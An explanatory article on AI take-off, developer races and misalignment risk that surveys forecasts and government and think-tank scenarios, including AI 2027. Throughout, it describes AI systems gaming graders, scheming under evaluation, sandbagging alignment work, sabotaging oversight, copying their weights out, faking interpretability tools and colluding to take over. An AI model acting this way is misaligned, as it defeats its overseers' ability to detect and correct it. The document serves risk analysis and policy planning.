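# AI take-off under a developer race: how AI that exceeds human experts could raise misalignment risk

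## What take-off, misalignment and a developer race mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), a take-off is a period of months to a few years in which progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research. The main worry is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against human interests. Companies and governments that race one another through a take-off may cut short their safety work, which aims to make AI act as intended, keep it under human control and keep it out of malicious hands. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by the British Government Office for Science, describes a future of this kind in its "Take-Off" scenario. A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, useful for testing plans, and the Office attaches no probability to this one.

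The idea goes back to the first decades of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. A year later, a writer named Cade described a race in which nations would have to hand decisions to such machines or be at the mercy of nations that did. The novelist Vernor Vinge took up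 Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of much of the present vocabulary.

### The date of a take-off and its speed

Bostrom separates the question of when a take-off starts from how long it lasts. Someone can believe that machines will need another century to match a human adult but then only days to far surpass all of humanity, or can believe that take-off will start soon and proceed slowly. Forecasters now estimate the two quantities separately. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, put the median for the start in mid-2032, with a tenth percentile in 2027 and a ninetieth in 2085. Although that range spans more than half a century, Lifland gave a 60% chance that the step from AI that automates all coding to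 superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would take less than three years.

The speed of a take-off determines how much time people have to respond. In a slow take-off, which Bostrom defines as lasting decades or centuries, governments can negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one approach after another. In a moderate take-off, which lasts months or years, people can use existing institutions and security systems but have little time to build new ones. In a fast take-off, which lasts minutes, hours or days, people can rely only on preparations they have already made. Most of the scenarios that governments and think tanks now write describe moderate take-offs.

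A fast take-off need not involve a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

Published take-off durations can't be compared directly, because they have different start and end points. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) measures from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence, with a median estimate of about a year. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, starts later still and defines take-off as the time after AI has become a superhuman researcher.

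### Automated AI research and the expert threshold

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and judging the experiments that produce their successors. Companies pursue it openly. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher. The work includes writing and running the code for experiments, as well as what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of picking directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

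Automating only the coding speeds up AI research less than it speeds up the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times faster, but guess that research as a whole speeds up only about fivefold, because people still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They call this figure the progress multiplier. At a multiplier of five, one week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without it. Both forecasters stress that these numbers are judgements, but the reasoning about bottlenecks does not depend on them.

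Why should automation make progress accelerate, and not merely run at a higher constant speed? Bostrom offers a rough formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. While humans do the research, optimization power grows about as fast as companies can hire and equip people. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds optimization power for the next one. Whether this produces an intelligence explosion depends on recalcitrance, which may rise just as fast once researchers have used up the easy ideas.

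Ordinary tools are far from the crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, a commentary on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. An AI system that did nearly all of a developer's research would speed up its own improvement far more.

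The expert threshold is the point at which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that excels at mathematics and software but is poor at negotiation or strategy does not meet it. AI could automate AI research before reaching this threshold, because research is only one profession among many. The AI Futures Project places the superhuman AI researcher before AI that matches top experts across fields. If that order is right, a take-off could be well under way inside a few companies while the public still sees capable but uneven products.

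### How training can leave a model with unintended goals

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its goals in directly. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and a score determines which attempts the training procedure makes more likely. The goals a model learns therefore depend partly on what the score measures.

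A developer might train a model to repair faulty programs, giving it 1 point if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 otherwise. The developer wants working software, but the model can earn the point in two ways. It can find the fault and fix it, or it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, leaving the fault in place. If honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time on hard problems and the trick passes 90% of the time, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the trick. The developer can add an inspector who reads the code and marks down obvious cheating. This removes crude tricks but leaves the ones the inspector misses, so training now favours work that is good or that looks good to this inspector.

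So far this is a bad habit in one setting. It becomes worrying misalignment if what the model has learned carries over to new settings. The training record is little help in predicting whether it will, because "write working software", "make the tests pass" and "satisfy the grader" can all predict the same behaviour on tasks where the grader is accurate. These goals lead to different behaviour when nobody is checking, or when the model can alter the tests. Researchers disagree much more about how often training on flawed scores produces a broad and lasting goal, rather than a set of local tricks, than about whether it produces tricks at all.

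The difficulty is worse for research than for coding. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but judging whether an experiment contributed anything to a field takes expertise and often years. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention this gap as a reason that automated research might arrive late. The gap also affects safety, because a developer who trains AI to do research anyway must rely on weaker graders than one who trains AI to code.

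Three kinds of failure need separate names because they call for different remedies. The first is error, where a model is in effect trying to do the task but gets it wrong. It might misdiagnose a fault or cite a function that does not exist, a plausible fabrication that engineers call a hallucination. More capable models tend to make fewer such errors.

A model that games its grader produces what earns the score instead of what the developer wanted, as the model that recognises the test inputs does. Gaming can get worse as models become more capable, because they find more loopholes. The remedy is a better grader. Gaming can still be easy to see, and a programmer who reads the code may spot the trick at once.

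A model that hides its aims behaves well under inspection because inspection could lead to correction, and behaves differently when it can get away with it. Researchers also call this scheming. In *Detecting and Reducing Scheming in AI Models*, Apollo Research and OpenAI equate it with hidden misalignment and report behaviour consistent with it in controlled tests. Concealment is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, which means it recognises that it is, or may be, under test. Concealment also weakens the evidence from tests. If a well-aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time and a concealing one passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a model is well aligned rather than concealing by a factor of only 1.04. Punishing the failures that are found may teach the model to be honest or to conceal better, and the two can look alike from the outside for some time.

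### The developer race

A developer race is competition in which companies or states gain from reaching a capability first, and so feel pressure to move faster than they otherwise would. Even a careful developer that wants another six months of safety testing may skip it for fear that a less careful rival will overtake it in that time. The key quantity is the lead, which is how many months or years the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, because it limits how long the front-runner can pause without losing its place.

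Companies compete for customers, investment and staff, and during a take-off perhaps for a lasting advantage. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expects feedback loops in fast-moving scenarios to let the leading closed laboratories extend their lead. That would make it worse to come second. States, above all the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. The two contests also merge, since governments may partner with their own companies to beat an adversary.

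The race between companies and the race between governments differ in who could stop them. A government can impose a common rule that limits the speed of development for every company within its borders at once. No authority can do the same to governments, so a national rule that stops the race at home may increase fears of losing the one abroad. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating its own research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. One would expect roughly this behavior from a worried participant in a race, though an outsider may find it inconsistent.

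### The chain from take-off to loss of control

Take-off scenarios join these ideas into a causal chain with four links:

1. Automated research shortens the calendar time between one generation of AI and the next, and with it the time for safety work.
2. The race discourages any developer from adding time back.
3. Unintended goals arise in training and go undetected.
4. Deployment gives the systems power over functions that people depend on, so that the goals have consequences.

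All four appear in the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, but each can be disputed. The time available for safety work might not shrink meaningfully if scarce computing power holds research back, or if AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else. On the other side, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human institutions work on far longer timescales than an intelligence explosion would allow. Even in a race, a developer with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind, and one that expects an accident to ruin it has selfish reasons to wait. Hidden goals may be rare, or AI systems may pursue them clumsily enough for monitors to catch. Organisations can also decline to give AI systems the access and authority that would make a hidden goal dangerous.

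Definitions of "loss of control", the last step in this chain, vary. Apollo Research found that some cover failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent ones. It proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control is most likely to be lost gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. If so, there may be warning signs, but it may not be obvious when to act.

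The full sequence of four steps is less likely than any one of them. If each step has a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the whole sequence has about a 24% chance. At 90% each, it has about a 66% chance. These figures cover only this route. A single careful developer with no rivals could still miss a hidden goal in its AI, and an institution could hand too much authority to a misaligned system without any take-off.

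## Why published take-off scenarios score safety and cooperation low

The Government Office for Science published its Take-Off scenario on 15 June 2026 as one of five stories about AI in 2030. The Office wrote them with the UK's AI Security Institute and the science and technology department, and scored each on six scales. Take-Off is the only one with the lowest mark on both safety and global cooperation. Those marks record the writers' choices rather than findings about what a take-off would do to the world, so the reasons for the choices deserve more attention than the numbers.

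### The six scales

The scales measure what the Office calls critical uncertainties, factors that it thinks matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can forecast well:

- **Capability:** how far AI improves by 2030, and where it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use the best systems.
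- **Safety**, which the Office labels "Security": whether AI acts as intended, stays under human control and resists malicious use.
- **Adoption:** how widely people and organisations use AI, and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them.
- **Global cooperation:** how far nations work together on AI, and whether competition over it feeds conflict.

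A high score is good on safety and cooperation but not on labour displacement, where a 5 means that large numbers of people lose their jobs. Each scale covers the range that the Office finds plausible for 2030, so a 1 on capability still means AI well ahead of what existed in mid-2026, and a 5 on safety still leaves some malicious use.

A safety score of 1 means that AI systems often do things nobody intended and escape human control, people cannot fully explain the systems' reasoning, and malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. A score of 5 means that systems act as intended and stay under control, people can follow their reasoning, and accidents and abuse are rarer and milder. Even at a cooperation score of 5, countries compete over AI and build it into their armed forces, but they agree on common standards for governing it, and the supply of chips is fairly steady. At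 1, rivalry over the most powerful systems divides the world, causes conflict and disrupts supply.

Each score combines several factors into one digit. The safety score covers alignment, control, malicious use and interpretability (how well people can understand what goes on inside a model). Two scenarios could both score 2 on safety, one because criminals widely misuse AI and the other because AI systems disobey their operators.

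### How experts cut 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the method, which dates from 2023 and drew on more than 70 experts. The organisers grouped 27 uncertainties into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as "more safe" and "less safe", which produced 32 combinations. They admitted that such either-or choices were unrealistic, but they needed to keep the number of combinations manageable.

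They then checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors each have two possible outcomes. Thirteen combinations survived. Experts voted on these to find a set that was diverse and interesting enough, which left five.

The link between a take-off and low scores already appears in these pairwise judgements, in which participants thought low cooperation fitted best with poor safety and high capability. They reasoned that the world at the time had both little cooperation on AI and safety problems, so the two might be related, and that highly capable systems might set off an arms race.

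The 2026 edition keeps this framework but separates labour displacement from adoption, which makes six factors. It also explains more fully why it expects high capability to go with low safety. Safeguards and governance tend to lag behind capability, and may fall further behind the faster it grows. The Government Office for Science adds that developers have no known method for making models reliably follow their operators' intent, and that investment in capability may be more than a hundred times that in alignment research. Poor cooperation makes this worse, because countries duplicate or dispute one another's safety standards and a race encourages them to disregard the risks.

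According to the same notes, dangerous AI or very capable AI might instead frighten governments into cooperating. A take-off with a cooperation score of 4 would therefore be consistent with the Office's reasoning, but none of the five stories describes one.

### The Take-Off story and its marks

From 2029, the leading AI systems in the story are past the expert threshold, which scores a 5 for capability. Automated AI research leads to rapid rounds of self-improvement, and larger training runs and more efficient algorithms bring further gains. The systems learn continuously, pursue goals over any length of time, and coordinate with one another too quickly and in too great numbers for people to supervise. They make decades of scientific progress in years, although clinical trials still delay new drugs. AI companies still pay people to record their screens while they solve the tasks that AI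 finds hard.

The United States controls the best systems. Its leading AI companies have merged into a partnership with the government, and China, which is close behind, has nationalised its AI sector. The US government uses the newest systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. Distribution scores 2 rather than 1, probably because publicly available systems, which are about six months behind the frontier, remain fairly cheap.

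Cooperation scores 1 because relations between the powers are as tense as in the Cold War. Governments believe even a small lead in capability could leave an adversary defenceless against cyberattack, so they act more recklessly to avoid falling behind for good. Rival alliances multiply, export controls reshape chip supply, and automated decisions leave less time to correct a misjudgement.

The arms race and commercial pressure push AI into critical systems. Economic growth returns to the rate of the post-war boom, and a shortage of computing power is the main limit on use, so adoption scores 4. Labour displacement scores 5 because AI mainly replaces workers, and only half of those replaced find new jobs. Both scores also matter for safety. People still sign off on the big decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives a misaligned system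 more room to act.

Safety scores 1 because the leading system is misaligned. During training, it picked up the goal of resisting human control without its operators noticing, and it now controls critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its weights to an outside server. But every incident looks isolated or doubtful, every fix seems to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check.

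People dismiss the warnings partly because stopping would set the partnership back in the race and partly because the system makes stopping look unnecessary, and each reason strengthens the other. To act on them, the partnership would have to give up some of its lead over China based on a leaked memo and a few ambiguous incidents.

Take-Off scores a 1 on safety because of the system's hidden goal and how much the system controls. The story does not fit the whole definition of a 1, which includes severe and widespread malfunctions. Errors in Take-Off are exceptionally rare, and the leading systems resist attempts to trick them past their safeguards. No disaster has happened by 2030. The Office describes possible disasters in an outlook for the following decade, in which the system could attack infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep or extend its power, and in the most extreme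 case could threaten human existence.

"Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", an earlier version of this story from the Government Office for Science's 2023 set, scored 4 on safety. In it, a large company launches a system that can apparently complete almost any task. The system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is well behaved or has recognised that it is being tested. For 2026, the Office merged this story with "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which already had a 1 on safety, and gave the result a 1. It also lowered the cooperation score from 2 to 1 because the race had become a key theme.

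The score falls from 4 to 1 because readers of the newer story learn that the system is deceiving everybody, whereas the older story leaves the evaluators' doubt unresolved. The drop does not reflect any new measurement of how dangerous a take-off would be. An official in either story would see much the same thing: a system that passes its tests and some people who do not trust the results.

### The other four scenarios

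These are the marks for all five, taken from the headings of the stories:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Safety | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

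The scores in the Office's chart descriptions sometimes differ from those in the headings by about a point, as with cooperation in Augmented Growth, so a one-point gap does not mean much.

In the Office's scenarios, low cooperation does not by itself produce low safety. Transformation Economy has the same cooperation score as Take-Off but scores 4 on safety. In that scenario, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, two American companies dominate the market, and technical research has kept systems broadly in line with what their operators want.

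The matching 1s make the scenarios look more comparable than they are. Transformation Economy's account of cooperation is mostly about countries such as the UK depending on foreign technology and losing bargaining power, and it includes no Cold War-style arms race. The AI is also less capable. The Government Office for Science warns that full automation of AI research could follow after 2030 in this scenario too, and could make it much harder to keep systems aligned. The absence of a take-off may explain the 4 on safety as much as good research does.

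Safety can also score low without a take-off. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 and capability scores 1, the lowest on the scale, but safety still scores only 2. Open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, users can easily remove the open models' safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators also occasionally lose control of their systems through misalignment, sabotage or a cascade of failures among several AI agents. The rogue systems then gather resources, evade shutdown and coordinate vast numbers of copies.

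Slow Burn has the same capability score as Open Frontier but gets a 4 on safety. Cuts in investment have constrained safety research in both stories, but in Slow Burn organisations often give AI only limited access and autonomy, and cyber defence generally keeps pace with attack.

Augmented Growth scores 5 on both safety and cooperation because earlier dangerous accidents spurred technical research and pushed allied governments to agree on standards. Even in this scenario, compliance is partial and countries increasingly suspect one another of cheating.

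Take-Off is the only scenario that combines very capable AI, broad authority for that AI and an intense race. The table cannot show how much each factor contributes, because no scenario changes one and holds the others fixed. The Office wrote two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and only one in which it takes off, and none that combines a take-off with better cooperation.

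### A second take-off, built from yes-or-no questions

A year earlier, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* had set out five scenarios with two endings each, and one of the five is also called Take-off. The Centre started from 25 possible drivers of AI's future and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a question with a yes or no answer:

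| Parameter | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably carries out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not developers use it that way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election |
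| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that keeps AI on their goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead over China | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
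| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict AI development above some threshold |

Nine such questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by looking at answers in pairs and threes, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments were unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. This choice tied low cooperation to fast progress before anyone wrote the stories.

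The Centre also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it wanted to limit the number of scenarios and thought misuse scenarios would be more relevant to policy. It did not think the omitted worlds were unlikely. Some of the pessimism in these sets comes from such judgements about what officials need to prepare for.

The Centre's Take-off scenario assumes low safety from the start rather than scoring it out of five. In it, the US and Chinese governments back their leading developers with subsidies, chips and classified data. Models get only minimal checks before release, and decision-makers consider any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage unacceptable. Deeper work on alignment and control has to wait. The best Chinese developers start only a few months behind the Americans, so this limit on delay rules out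 almost any useful pause.

The story follows an invented American company, FrontierAI, and an invented Chinese one, UnboundAI. By mid-2026, AI agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms at the leading American companies, but the overall speedup is only 1.5 times because computing power is limited. In 2027, agents triple the previous pace of research at both companies, and by the summer of 2028 they have automated nearly all of their research.

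Safety problems develop slowly. AI systems grade one another's work and reward flattery, so agents learn to present weak results as very promising. By September 2027, a small team at FrontierAI is worried because the models behave too well. The company's lie detectors use older models as a baseline, but those models may have learned the same tricks. Executives dismiss the concern, and researchers who persist face security clearance delays and quiet demotions. The government ignores a domestic competitor's request to slow development.

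Competition also drives the companies to release open models. FrontierAI publishes an open-weight model at the end of 2027 because American officials fear that China will otherwise supply the world's open AI. UnboundAI responds with its own two days later. Early in 2029, UnboundAI releases a superintelligent system called Sage in three sizes, two of them open. Terrorists use a copy without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus. Intelligence agencies spot the signs in time to prevent an epidemic, but a few travellers die.

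By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations and people approve what the systems recommend. The scenario then splits into different endings. In "The cognitive revolution", AI mostly serves human welfare. Economic growth reaches double digits and most countries pay a basic income, but the systems also have their own interests and people feel that they have lost control. In "Loss of control", most of the advanced systems turn out to have been deceiving people. In early 2032 they kill, replace or blackmail political and corporate leaders, then build a successor that pursues a compromise among their different goals. Humanity survives in comfortable enclaves that people are not allowed to leave.

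Both endings follow the same race, skipped tests and silenced researchers up to early 2030. One then leads to abundance and the other to defeat, depending on what goals the systems happened to acquire. The scenario therefore illustrates how a race can leave people unable to find out whether their AI is misaligned until they can no longer do anything about it. It does not support the broader claim that racing makes AI misaligned.

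### One partnership or many developers

The two take-off scenarios differ greatly in who holds power. The British scenario has one American partnership, one nationalised Chinese rival and almost no open models near the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations' scenario has several developers in each country and many open models. The Centre revised its Take-off endings late in the project to reflect a less concentrated field, after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had released competitive open-weight models.

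In the British version, merging the companies does not end the race. The partnership removes competition among the leading American developers, but safety still scores 1 because the rivalry with China gives the partnership the same reason to hurry. A merged organisation could decide to slow down without persuading domestic competitors. However, the merger also means that few outsiders can examine the newest system, and that one hidden goal can affect every critical function the system runs.

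When there are many developers, no one developer can decide for the rest. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. In the Centre's darker ending, the misaligned systems have conflicting goals, and each avoids open conflict for fear of mutual destruction, but they settle their differences by bargaining among themselves at humanity's expense. Their variety does not protect people in this scenario, though some people hope that different AI systems would keep one another in check.

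Nobody in these scenarios agrees to slow down, which the Centre for Future Generations blames on a lack of trust and the difficulty of verification. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a harmless language model or a military system. The Centre suspects that governments may cooperate only after an incident serious enough to force them to.

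Its Diplomacy scenario illustrates this. AI again accelerates its own development, and alignment is just as hard. Then a model called Nova copies itself to rented servers and obtains about $140,000 through scams and theft before its developer shuts it down. Frightened governments hold a summit and jointly fund safety research. In the better ending, this research produces a robust way to stop AI systems from scheming, and an international treaty enforces its use. In the worse ending, cooperation partly backfires because the US and China have agreed to keep their most capable models from the public while development continues in private. Foreign safety institutes and academics therefore lack access to the systems they are trying to make safe.

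The Centre also describes an Arms race scenario, in which both governments set safety aside. It ends in either a war over Taiwan or an uneasy truce among three blocs, and no AI system seizes power in either ending. The danger from extreme rivalry in this scenario is mainly conflict between states.

### What the marks can and cannot show

Like the Office, the Centre gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It considered adding them but chose to focus on the decisions that lead to each future. Take-Off's safety score of 1 therefore describes how bad things are if the scenario happens. Someone who gives it a 1% chance and someone who gives it 40% can both accept the score. In the 2023 exercise, some experts thought a catastrophic outcome was implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

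The number of scenarios with low marks doesn't indicate likelihood either, because experts chose the original set for its variety. It also doesn't make sense to add up a scenario's marks. Take-Off and Transformation Economy both total 18, although a deceptive AI controls critical systems in Take-Off and the main problem in Transformation Economy is mass unemployment.

The British scenarios also leave out any new UK government policy, so that officials can test their own ideas against them. The 2023 set went further and excluded largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require policy. For 2026 the Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. The scores are still for a future in which Britain adopts no new policy, so some of them must be worse than they would be in a real forecast. This probably matters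 less for the two lowest scores in Take-Off, because they depend mainly on the US and Chinese governments, which do act in the scenario. British policy has more influence over how British institutions adopt AI.

Citing the low marks as evidence that a take-off leads to poor safety and poor cooperation would be circular, because the writers assumed that connection when they chose which combinations to develop. The similarity between the two organisations' scenarios adds a little support, but less than it seems to, because they did not work independently. The Centre saw the UK's use of morphological analysis, which checks combinations against one another, as support for its choice of method. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised on both sets of scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose AI Futures Project published its own take-off scenario, *AI 2027*,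 gave the Centre feedback.

The scores are more useful for finding where a plan would fail. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has used three of the scenarios, including Take-Off, in this way. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would cope.

Safety tests before each new model's release might work well enough in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, a model could pass and then lose its safeguards when users modify their own copies, so a government would also need defences against models already in circulation. In Take-Off, the model would pass because it conceals its goals, so the government would have to limit what any AI system may control, however well it scores, before the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces come to depend on it.

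## The view that racing into take-off risks losing control

Some researchers think that a race through take-off could well end with AI systems in charge, and that governments should slow or stop the race before then. They include forecasters at the AI Futures Project, staff of the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the practice of training AI from human feedback. They disagree about the odds and the remedy but share most of the following argument, though each of its premises has its own opponents.

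1. Once AI does most AI research, it will go from roughly human skill to far beyond human experts within months or a few years. People who expect gradual progress deny this, because they think experiments, chips and the physical world will hold research back.
2. Current training methods could easily give such systems unintended goals, and developers might not find out until the systems were hard to stop. People who think misalignment is manageable deny this. They expect bad goals to be rare, or to show up early in weaker systems.
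3. A developer or state that fears losing its lead will not take the extra time that safety needs. People who trust a careful leader deny this, because they think a front-runner far enough ahead would spend some of its lead on safety.
4. Losing control of such systems would be permanent, and worse than letting a rival get ahead. Anyone who would accept a sizeable risk of losing control to avoid defeat by China denies the second half of this.
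5. A common rule on the speed of development would buy time, and people could use the time to make AI safer. Supporters of deterrence think the threat of sabotage could restrain a reckless state without any agreement. Others doubt that states would keep to one.

Proponents conclude that governments should limit or halt development of the most capable AI until people know how to control it. None of the premises has to be certain. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the first four are all true may still find that far too high when human survival is at stake.

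### How the race unfolds in *AI 2027*

The best-known version of the argument is a story, *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month from mid-2025. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent.

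| Model | Date in the story | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | What people can tell about its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times, later 2 | It often flatters researchers, and lies in a few rigged demonstrations |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | It could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, but nobody knows whether it would try |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, and about 25 by August | It lies less as training goes on, or lies better |
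| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Several odd test results suggest sabotage |

Each model helps build the next. Agent-1 helps train Agent-2, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help find the two advances behind Agent-3. One is a way for a model to learn quickly from answers that took a lot of computation to produce. The other lets the model reason in numbers, which carry more information than English sentences. This makes the model more capable, but people can no longer read its reasoning.

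In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because the company doesn't have enough computing power for experiments and Agent-3 is bad at choosing which ones to run.

Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2. By the autumn DeepCent is just two months behind.

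### Ambiguous warnings and a vote

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's safety team cannot directly inspect a model's goals. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and only slightly rewards honesty, and graders can tell honest answers from convincing ones only in narrow areas where answers can be checked. As a result, Agent-4 develops the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats its developers' rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

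The first real clue comes from adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise normally makes a model worse at its work, but here it improves performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly and the noise had disrupted that effort. Tools that read the model's internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover.

Agent-4's behavior could have innocent explanations. AI models often produce strange results, and Agent-4 has to think about takeover for its alignment research. But it sometimes thinks about takeover during other work too. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to do this.

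At fifty times the normal pace, two months of research produces more algorithmic progress than eight ordinary years. Even a short pause therefore seems to sacrifice a great deal of progress, and the evidence for pausing is circumstantial. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people's votes.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4, still misaligned and now more careful, designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but wrongly classifies the model's thoughts as harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more authority.

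China, now three months behind and alarmed by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning, though earlier, with a two-month lead, they had felt unable to stop. If governments behave like this, a longer lead won't add much safety.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 persuades the US military in 2028 that it needs AI-run weapons to match China's, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. The two systems then arrange a peace deal in which a joint successor replaces them. The successor serves the AIs, though people believe it serves humanity. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, but in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control at December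 2027, during an economic boom.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict one another, which is finally enough for the company to shut Agent-4 down.

Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. By studying many such flawed models, researchers find a training method that works, and they have an aligned model by January 2028.

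OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. To win it back, the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The safety team is still divided over whether it is aligned, partly because AIs wrote most of the tests. In the story it is aligned, and the United States eventually makes a deal with China.

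Caution therefore delays superintelligence by only a few months. The good outcome also depends on Agent-4 not fighting back, people still being able to follow its research, and a working alignment method being found within about three months. The AI 2027 website says that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, and stresses that it is not a recommendation.

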